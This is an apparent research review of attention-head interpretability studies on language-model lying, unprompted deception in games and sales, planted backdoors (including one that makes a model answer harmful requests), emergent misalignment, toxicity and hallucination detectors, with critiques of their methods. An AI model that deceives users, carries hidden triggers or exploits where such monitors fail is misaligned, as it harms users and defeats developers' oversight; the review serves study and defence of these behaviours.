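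The same 46 heads were also tested on other topics and with other lying prompts. With one prompt, copying these heads brought accuracy within 5 percentage points of the honest model's on all six topics. With another, which asked for "inaccurate" answers, accuracy reached only 42% on scientific statements and 28% on statements about companies. These lower figures are hard to interpret because guessing would give 50%. The model no longer reliably gives wrong answers, but it may not be answering honestly either.

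The study has no comparison with 46 random heads from the same layers. It also doesn't establish what the heads carry, because their outputs in the honest run could contain either the instruction to be honest or the answer itself. Copying the heads' outputs from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value would distinguish these possibilities. The model should still judge the statement it was given correctly if the heads carry the instruction, but should give the other statement's answer if they carry the answer.

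In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) removed heads instead of copying their outputs. They used questions that Llama-3.1-8B rarely gets wrong but almost always answers falsely when told to lie. A greedy search picked the heads whose removal reduced lying the most. With 12 of its 1,024 heads set to zero, the model was told to lie but gave false answers about as rarely as it did without that instruction. Their measure counts anything except a correct answer as a lie, so nonsensical answers can't explain the drop.

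A greedy search can pick up chance effects, and the main results don't include a comparison with removing 12 random heads. The evidence on longer replies is an example in which the model was told to lie about Jeff Bezos. It called him a line cook before 20 heads were removed and the founder of Amazon afterwards. Huan and colleagues used steering vectors, not head removal, when they tested general knowledge and a simulated sales agent, so the results don't show how removing the heads affects other abilities.

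Their other experiments suggest what some of the heads may do. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the model was told to lie, these tokens read the subject of the question around layer 10 and words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token then read from them around layer 13. Some of the 12 heads may therefore carry the lying instruction to where the reply begins, and they might carry other instructions too. An easy check would be to remove the heads when the user asks for an answer in French or in capital letters.

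### Lying without an instruction

A model that lies because its user asked it to is behaving as intended. Developers worry more about a model that lies to serve some goal, and the heads that matter in the first case may not matter in the second. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studies both cases, but patches single heads only for instructed lying, where it finds the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. For prompts that give a strong incentive to lie but no instruction, it tracks how activations change from layer to layer.

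In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) tested heads on unprompted lying. They built five situations in which deception is advantageous, including a card game that rewards bluffing and a used-car sale in which only the seller knows about the defects. No prompt told the model to deceive. The software had a record of the hidden facts, so it could label a false claim about cards without a human judge.

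They also looked for when a model commits to deceiving. They cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised that share by more than 30 percentage points, for example from 20% to 70%, they called it a commitment. With 50 samples at each cutoff, a 30-point rise is about three standard errors, so chance alone would seldom produce one at a given sentence.

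To choose heads, the researchers compared each deceptive commitment in the card game with an honest sentence sampled from the same point. For each head, they estimated how much copying in its output from the honest sentence would lower the probability of the deceptive one. They then took the smallest set of heads that halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. Across the four models, these sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of a model's heads.

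Merrill and Srivastava then tested these fixed sets in the other four situations. The probability per token of the deceptive sentence fell by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. With random heads, including sets matched by layer, the drop was usually less than 15%, though it reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Few claims about heads for unintended behaviour have passed such a demanding transfer test.

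However, the measure covers only the exact wording of one sentence. Halving the probability of each token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still produce a different lie. The source of the copied outputs also matters, because the honest sentence came from the same scene as the deceptive one, while a control with deceptive sentences took them from unrelated scenes. A stricter control would copy from a different deceptive sentence at the same point in the same scene.

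The evidence on actual behaviour is weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut-off, starting from points where deception was likely. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They expect longer steering to reduce it further, because the model can commit to deceiving again once the steering stops. As with sycophancy, steering results are weak evidence of what the heads normally write.

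The selected heads may also matter less for lies that develop gradually. Only 16% of the deceptive runs by GPT-OSS-20B contained a sharp commitment, compared with 58% for the Qwen model. Some of the labels are doubtful because, in a maze situation, any advice that leaves the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide is only confused.

Attention partly predicted whether a commitment was coming. Classifiers trained on attention in four situations and tested on the fifth had average AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73, while classifiers that used only the words never exceeded 0.55. Because the attention measures pool all the heads, these results support the claim that the model's attention as a whole is predictive, but not that any one head is.

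### Answers that the supplied text does not support

A model that summarises a report may add a claim that the report doesn't contain. *Lookback Lens* (2024) introduced a way to detect such claims from where heads attend as the model writes. For each head and each new token, it calculates a lookback ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

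Here $\bar{A}_{\text{context}}$ is the head's average weight on a token of the supplied text, and $\bar{A}_{\text{new}}$ is its average weight on a token of the reply so far. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the reply. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses the averaged ratios of all the heads to estimate whether that stretch is supported.

Because the formula uses averages, a head that spreads its weight evenly always has a ratio of 0.5, however long the source is. This does not hold for the focus score for prompt injection, which uses totals. But the lookback ratio can still change with the length of the reply. Suppose a head keeps 0.80 of its weight on a 1,000-token source and 0.20 on the reply. After 40 tokens of reply, the average weight per token is 0.0008 for the source and 0.005 for the reply, so the ratio is 0.14. After 160 tokens, the reply's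 average has fallen to 0.00125, and the ratio is 0.39. If unsupported claims are more common in one part of a summary, a classifier could learn to detect a claim's position instead of whether the source supports it.

Nearly inactive heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, which then acts as an attention sink. If that token counts as part of the source, such a head will seem to attend closely to the source. A head can also attend to the source when the model's answer is unsupported. For example, a summary may attribute the chief executive's salary to the finance director even though the model attended to the right paragraph throughout.

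A later paper, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), used Llama-3-8B to compare methods for finding the individual tokens that a source doesn't support. The lookback detector consistently had the lowest F1 score, because its classifier had largely learned to label every token as supported. Classifiers can easily learn to do this when unsupported tokens are rare. If 3 tokens in 100 are unsupported, a detector that labels every token as supported is 97% accurate, but its F1 score for finding unsupported tokens is zero.

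The lookback method also seemed to perform poorly on long sources, when summarising and when turning tables of data into text. A rival detector that uses only attention within the reply scored highest on those two tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lookback method, which scores stretches of text but had to label single tokens here. Still, it may not work for marking the exact words that are wrong.

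The detector is also hard to move to another model, because the classifier learns a separate coefficient for each head, and the fifth head of layer 12 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. *LEMON* (2026) proposes monitors that learn from attention maps and are meant to work on models not used in their training. Both approaches support at most a prediction claim. To find out whether a head's low attention to the source causes unsupported answers, a researcher would have to increase that attention and count the errors.

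### Planted triggers

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples that make it behave normally until a prompt contains a chosen trigger. Researchers can also plant backdoors themselves, so that they know which words cause the behaviour and what the model should do in response. They can write the same prompt with and without the trigger, and they often have a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added. Researchers have no comparably clear reference for sycophancy or unprompted lying. Even with a planted backdoor, they know only the trigger and the behaviour, not which heads are responsible, because the fine-tuning may have changed every layer.

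Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in each of two models. The triggers made the models label world news as sport, refuse every request, or comply with harmful requests. To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger and inserted it into prompts without the trigger. The heads that most raised the probability of the attacker's reply ranked highest. They then set the top heads to zero on prompts with the trigger and measured how often the attack still worked:

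| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabel news | 100% | 95% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse everything | 100% | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | Answer harmful requests | 76% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabel news | 92% | 85% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refuse everything | 100% | 88% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer harmful requests | 79% | 77% | 67% | 54% |

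The paper's summary says that removing about 3% of heads (roughly 32) cuts attack success by over 90%, but this is true in only two of the six cases. The paper also doesn't compare these results with the effect of removing random heads.

In the Llama model that refuses everything, inserting the output of a single head raised the per-token probability of the planted refusal by about 20%, but removing the eight highest-ranked heads hardly affected the attack. The ranking roughly measures how much a head can help produce the refusal, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that removing the head will weaken the attack.

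A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found a more basic problem with how the original test measured the backdoor that makes the model refuse everything. The test counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The replication used new prompts and had another language model judge the replies, after checking a sample by hand. With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the exact sentence appeared in only 65% of replies, but the model still refused about 99% of the time. In 58 of 256 replies, it used a variation on "We are sorry" instead.

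In Qwen2.5, removing heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. On prompts without the trigger, answers started to get worse after just two heads were removed, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. In both models, no number of removed heads weakened the backdoor without also harming responses to prompts that lacked the trigger.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a better result for a similar backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each head an on-off switch and trained the switches to stop the attack while preserving normal replies. Switching off about 37 heads (3.61%) reduced attack success from 100% to 6.6%, and to 14.4% on prompts from a different dataset. The overlap between the model's replies to triggered prompts and normal answers rose from 3% to 63%, so a rewording of the refusal can't explain the drop. Scores on two of three general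 tests changed by at most a point, and the third fell by about three.

This is evidence that removing the group of heads weakens the backdoor with some specificity. It doesn't show that heads are the best unit for describing the backdoor. Yu, Fu and colleagues also tested much smaller units inside the attention and MLP layers, and switching off 0.42% of them reduced attack success to 0.4% on the different dataset. An earlier paper, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), found that MLP layers were the most important part of the backdoors it studied.

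*SafeSeek* also includes a clear case of false success, in which the intervention broke the model. Without one part of the training method, attack success fell to zero, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 72.5% to zero.

The result can depend as much on how heads are altered as on which heads are chosen. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single heads in important layers of Qwen2.5-7B attend equally to every position, and attack success fell by 38% to 60%. In *Backdoor Attribution*, setting the top one or two heads to zero had no effect on a backdoor with nearly the same trigger. The two studies used separately trained backdoored models, which may account for some of the difference. But making a head attend equally to every position may itself disrupt the backdoor, a doubt that also applied to Zhou and colleagues' refusal heads.

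Some heads that respond to a trigger also function when no trigger is present. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger, planted during pretraining, switches the language of the output. The heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally represent the output language. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, is between 0.18 and 0.43. Two groups of 20 heads that share 10 would score 0.33. Deleting the trigger heads might therefore also affect how the model chooses a language when no trigger is present.

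A component can also look important just because it helps write the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns of this for late-layer features in a model that switches to French when it sees a trigger. A feature may rank highly because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. A head could rank highly for the same reason, and testing it on ordinary French prompts would help show whether it does.

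The head-finding methods of Yu, Zhou and colleagues and of Yu, Fu and colleagues both require a known trigger, so a developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't use them as they stand. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* avoids this requirement by looking for unusually high similarity among a model's heads. But the similarity appears when a prompt contains the trigger, so a check on ordinary prompts could miss the backdoor.

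### Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful example can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads responsible for it in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They fine-tuned one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

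For each version, they defined the misaligned direction as the average difference in the residual stream between misaligned and acceptable replies. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original in that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five of 368 for all three versions. Random lists of five would almost never overlap this much. However, all three versions started from the same weights, and their directions came from the same 50 pairs of replies, so the overlap may be smaller in models trained and tested more independently.

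Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of the five heads with those of the original model on the same text. This is a natural replacement for a behaviour that fine-tuning has introduced. A language model judged the new replies:

| Training examples | Misaligned replies | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
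| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers, and the chosen heads did better than all ten. Only coherent replies could count as misaligned, and the number of coherent replies rose in all three versions, so damage to the model didn't lower the rates.

This is sound but small-scale evidence for a removal claim about each group of five heads. The test used nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. Accuracy on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one question, but 30 questions are too few to rule out side effects. The heads may also pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, because using the original model's outputs undoes those changes too.

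A separate measurement suggests that much of the effect lies outside these heads. On ten other prompts, Haseeb and Tahir measured how much fine-tuning had raised each model's preference for a misaligned reply over an acceptable one. Setting the five heads to zero removed about 23% of that increase in the medical model, 50% in the financial one and 38% in the sports one.

No published study appears to link particular heads to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. The closest work, *reward-lens* (2026), examines reward models, which give the scores. In two of them, a component's direct contribution to the score did not predict how much the component mattered when the experimenters intervened on it. A search for reward-hacking heads that relied only on direct contributions could therefore pick the wrong ones.

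## Checking whether a few heads carry the behaviour

The five heads that Haseeb and Tahir replaced accounted for only part of what fine-tuning had changed. The number of heads a behaviour depends on matters in practice because a developer can monitor or delete five heads, but deleting five hundred would probably damage the model too much to be worth it.

### Plotting effect against number of heads

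Researchers can measure this with a concentration curve. They test each head's causal effect on one set of prompts, rank the heads, and then remove or patch the top $k$ together on new prompts, for increasing values of $k$. If $M_0$ measures the behaviour in the intact model, $M_k$ measures it after the removal, and $M_{\text{none}}$ is its value when the behaviour is absent, the share of the effect is

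$$C(k) = \frac{M_0 - M_k}{M_0 - M_{\text{none}}}$$

The top $k$ heads have to be removed together, because single-head effects don't add up when there is self-repair and redundancy. A second curve, for $k$ random heads, shows how much of the loss comes from general damage to the model.

Suppose two email assistants, A and B, have 1,000 heads each and obey 60 of 100 planted commands:

| Heads removed | A: commands obeyed | A: share | B: commands obeyed | B: share | Random heads: share |
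|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 30% | 59 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 12 | 80% | 57 | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 6 | 90% | 48 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% | 18 | 70% | 35% |

Obedience is concentrated in about five heads in A but seems to be spread across many heads in B. Removing 100 random heads produces half of the 70% effect seen at 100 heads, so the 70% overstates how much the chosen heads matter.

A steep curve well above the random one shows that a few heads are enough to make the difference. A flat curve doesn't rule this out, because the ranking may have missed those heads. Heads that duplicate each other, for example, rank near the bottom when tested one at a time.

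A claim that a few heads supply some share of an effect also needs to specify the total. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports that two heads in GPT-2 supply 75% of one layer's push towards a false statement in the prompt. This figure is limited evidence about the whole model because it covers only that layer's contribution.

A set of heads isn't necessarily specific to a behaviour just because removing it does more harm than removing random heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested circuits made of whole components in five models. Removing a task's circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size, but it harmed unrelated tasks about as much as its own, largely because the circuits shared the same MLP layers. Also plotting the effect on an unrelated task would reveal this.

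### A concentrated case: lying on instruction

The October 2026 study *Representations in Motion* plots such a curve for Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters used 20 system prompts that tell the model to lie, with up to 100 examples each. They averaged each head's output over the lying runs and patched that average into honest runs. Most heads had little effect when patched alone. When the experimenters patched the top $k$ heads together, for $k$ from 1 to 30, a few middle-layer heads recovered most of the effect on the answer, while equal numbers of random heads had almost no effect.

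If the average covers both true and false statements, it can't contain the answer to any particular one, so these heads probably carry something closer to the instruction to lie. Campbell and colleagues' experiment had not settled this. Huan and colleagues removed 12 heads from the same model, and their result also fits a mechanism for lying on instruction that is concentrated in a few heads.

A head can also contribute more than other heads without being enough to produce the behaviour alone. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines how a model picks a number when several would do. One head in layer 33 made a concentrated contribution to the choice, but restoring that head alone left the answer at 17, whereas the full intervention gave 15. A control head had almost no effect, but its output had changed only about 4% as much as the layer 33 head's, so it was a weak control.

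### A diffuse case: sign errors in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does everything else correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, gave a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong sign. The researchers replayed each solution up to the error and measured the wrong sign's lead, its logit minus the right sign's. The lead averaged 5.19 over 147 of Qwen's determinant errors, which were kept separate from those used to choose the components.

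| Removed at the error | Change in lead | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tested head | −0.17 | 0 |
| Five chosen MLP layers | −2.52 | 24 |
| Five random layers (average of 40 sets) | −0.42 | 2.1 |

Removing an MLP layer here means removing only the part of its output that lies along the direction separating plus from minus. The strongest head had less than 7% of the MLP layers' joint effect. Silencing all the heads in layer 77 together didn't correct any of the 147 errors either. The effect is also spread across the MLP layers, since the strongest one alone lowered the lead by only 0.46.

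This is good evidence against a single late head that writes the wrong sign in Qwen, but weaker evidence against a small group of heads somewhere in the model. Agarwal and colleagues tested 12 of Qwen's roughly 5,000 heads, chosen mainly by direct logit attribution, and removed them only at the position just before the sign. A head that tracks which term comes next could have acted several tokens earlier.

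In Gemma-3-27B, the heads tested on integration by parts had almost no direct contribution to the sign, but removing the few that favoured the wrong sign lowered that sign's lead by 0.80 on the 73 held-out errors. Removing the chosen MLP layers lowered it only slightly more, by 0.91, and each intervention corrected 5 of the errors. The gap was wider on the errors used to choose the components, where the lead fell by 1.64 without the heads and by 2.86 without the MLP layers. Agarwal and colleagues compare the heads' 0.80 with an MLP figure of 1.73, but the MLP figure covers only errors with a large initial lead.

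In Phi-4, direct attribution instead overstated a head's importance. One head had the largest direct contribution of any component compared, but removing it lowered the lead by at most 0.46, and the effect vanished when the researchers repeated the test. Removing the 15 highest-ranked MLP layers together lowered the lead on determinants by 1.34, when a typical lead was 17.8. On integration by parts, it raised the lead by 2.23. On held-out determinants, removing five random layers lowered the lead by 2.70, while removing the five chosen by the ranking lowered it by only 0.19. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Phi writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. That is plausible, but the larger effect of removing random layers also suggests that the ranking picked the wrong ones.

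In 97% of Phi's determinant errors, the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting the sign direction there changed only 6 of the 173 minus signs that Phi had written wrongly. So knowing roughly where a decision becomes visible doesn't mean that a few components control it.

### Toxicity heads in small and large models

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) looked for heads responsible for toxic language in three models. They used a lens, a trained decoder that turns an internal vector into a list of likely words. For each of 200 toxic prompts, they decoded every head's output at the last token and counted the toxic words among the 50 most likely.

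| Model | Heads | Top five heads' share of toxic words | Share if all heads were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 30% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 35% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 10% | 0.1% |

In the 8B model, setting the 15 highest-ranked heads to zero lowered toxicity by 16.7%, while removing 15 random heads raised it by 4.2%. In the 70B model, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that removing the flagged heads was no more effective than removing random ones. Toxicity fell by 4.1% with the flagged heads removed and by 0.5% with random heads removed, a gap that could easily be noise with only 40 prompts. They conclude that removal works only when the signal is concentrated enough.

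That explanation is reasonable but untested, as Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge. Fifteen heads are 1.5% of the heads in the smaller model but only 0.3% of those in the larger one, where 1.5% would be 75 heads. The last column of the table also complicates the idea that the larger model is more diffuse. The 70B model's top five heads hold about 100 times their equal share, compared with about 70 times in the 8B model. The raw share matters to a developer who can remove only a few heads, but a comparison of how evenly two models spread a behaviour across their heads should account for how many heads each has.

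This ranking may also flag the wrong heads, because it measures where toxic words are visible, not what each head causes. When Pettyjohn and colleagues compared whole types of component in the 8B model, visibility and effect were negatively correlated (−0.43). MLP outputs showed the weakest toxic signal, but changing them reduced toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as the original method of changing attention heads.

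The measured concentration also depends on the lens. In the 8B model, the top five heads accounted for between 16% and 35% of the signal across four lenses, though the same head ranked first under all four. Even in this model, the success of zeroing heads depended on the lens used to select them. Zeroing the top 15 heads from each ranking reduced toxicity by 16.7% with one lens and 7.3% with another, and hardly changed it with the other two.

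### The even-heads claim

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studies an error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question begins with "Q:" and ends with "A:", but answers correctly in a plainer format. Sandoval copied attention patterns in layer 10 from the plain format into the failing one. According to the paper, copying the patterns of any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads corrects the answer every time, copying only 7 never does, and odd-numbered heads never help. NYU Tandon's announcement, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, repeats the claim and adds a "60% accuracy improvement", but in the paper 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced. The announcement also says that overall performance was unaffected, which the paper doesn't test.

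The result is doubtful because head numbers are arbitrary labels. Reordering the heads in a layer, along with their matrices, leaves the model's calculations unchanged, and nothing in training treats even and odd positions differently. If 16 of 32 heads compared numbers and their positions were random, the probability that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. An indexing error in the code is a more likely explanation, although nobody seems to have shown one.

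The threshold is also implausibly sharp if the even heads' effects on the answer add up. If every set of 8 even heads succeeds and every set of 7 fails, the 8 weakest must together have a larger effect than the 7 strongest. With evenly spaced strengths, each head would have to be within about 12% of the average, and real heads usually differ far more than that.

The evidence is much weaker than the reported 1,000 trials make it seem. Sandoval always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer each time, and the narrow confidence interval around 100% means little. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers. The error appeared in two of them, and the repair worked in one of those two.

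Parts of the paper contradict each other. It states both that the repair needs all 32 heads and that any 8 even heads are enough. One figure shows single even heads succeeding every time, while a table gives single heads a 0% success rate. An appendix lists the "Q:" format as the prompt that works, although that format fails everywhere else in the paper. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times would take about 6.5 million runs. Finishing them one prompt at a time within the stated total of four to five hours would require over 360 runs a second.

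Another possible explanation is that the copying disrupted how the model processed the format, in a way that happened to favour "9.8". The two prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval matched them by position number, so the same position can hold different words. Testing many pairs of numbers, including ones where the number with more decimal places is larger, would show whether the copying restores the model's ability to compare numbers or just changes which answer it favours.

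No independent replication appears to have been published, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed for now. A useful replication would shuffle the head numbers before choosing "even" heads, record the logit difference at every $k$, and use random sets of 8 heads from the whole layer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

If the even-heads result were true, 12,870 different sets of 8 heads would repair the error equally well, and there would be no reason to call any one of them *the* mechanism. This is an example of the identifiability problem, in which the evidence may fit several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

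*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and 85 of the remaining circuits still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

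The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 different mappings between steps and neurons, covering both algorithms, in which altering the neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. So a perfect score on an intervention test didn't single out one explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

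These networks have no attention heads and perform only very simple tasks, so the counts don't carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale has to show why. In their experiments, training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

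Similar ambiguity can arise in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form, in which two circuits both match the model's performance within a set tolerance but share few connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to evidence that Llama-2-7B has several parallel pathways that write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning.

One pragmatic reply is that it may not matter if another explanation exists, as long as the first predicts what the model will do and lets a developer change it. This works well for a developer who wants to block a behaviour, provided the tests cover the conditions of use, but less well for someone who wants to rule out a hidden second route, because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour without including that route.

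Another option is to set stricter criteria for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues prefer criteria that justify excluding the other components as well as including the chosen ones, along with several independent kinds of test. For heads, that means removing the chosen heads from the full model as well as running them with everything else ablated. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation.

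Removing five heads might cut the number of commands a model obeys from 60 to 12, and that finding can be true whatever other circuits exist. Saying that those five heads are how the model obeys is a stronger claim, because it implies that no other set of heads explains the behaviour equally well. A steep concentration curve can't rule out such a set.

### Carrying a result to other prompts and models

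Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested how far one head result extends. In the original task, a model reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and completes it with either "Google" or "Apple". Two heads in GPT-2 small suppress the copied falsehood, and multiplying their attention to it by five makes the true answer much more common. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced this, then changed the prompts. The percentages count only replies that gave one of the two expected answers:

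| Prompt | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| Begins with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| Ends with a direct question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a direct question had about as much effect as changing the heads. The 94% figure overstates how well the combination worked, because it excludes the roughly one third of replies that gave neither expected answer. With those included, 64% of replies were true.

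The intervention's effect also depended on the topic. True answers became the majority only for vehicles, computers and internet products, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". On most other topics, the model still usually repeated the falsehood. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a similar case from earlier work, in which a head that seemed to control such answers was closely tied to geography and generalised poorly to other subjects.

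In Llama 3.1 8B, the same search found much less specialisation. Switching off the one head that clearly favoured the falsehood, or amplifying the two that most favoured the truth, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model spreads the behaviour across more heads or their method, which decodes each head's direct contribution, missed the important ones.

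Some results carry over. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Gemma 2B, a single model, in which the circuit that matches verbs to their subjects was highly consistent between English and Spanish. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so at most the type of head or the method for finding it can carry over. The overlap among Haseeb and Tahir's three versions suggests that results carry over more easily between models fine-tuned from the same weights.

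For a new prompt format, researchers should draw two curves, one using the original heads in their original order and one using all the heads, ranked again on separate prompts in the new format. If both curves are steep, the original result holds for the new format. If only the new ranking gives a steep curve, the behaviour is still concentrated but in different heads, as when detecting injections in agent tasks required different heads. If both are flat, the original heads no longer account for much of the behaviour, and the new ranking did not identify a small group to replace them.
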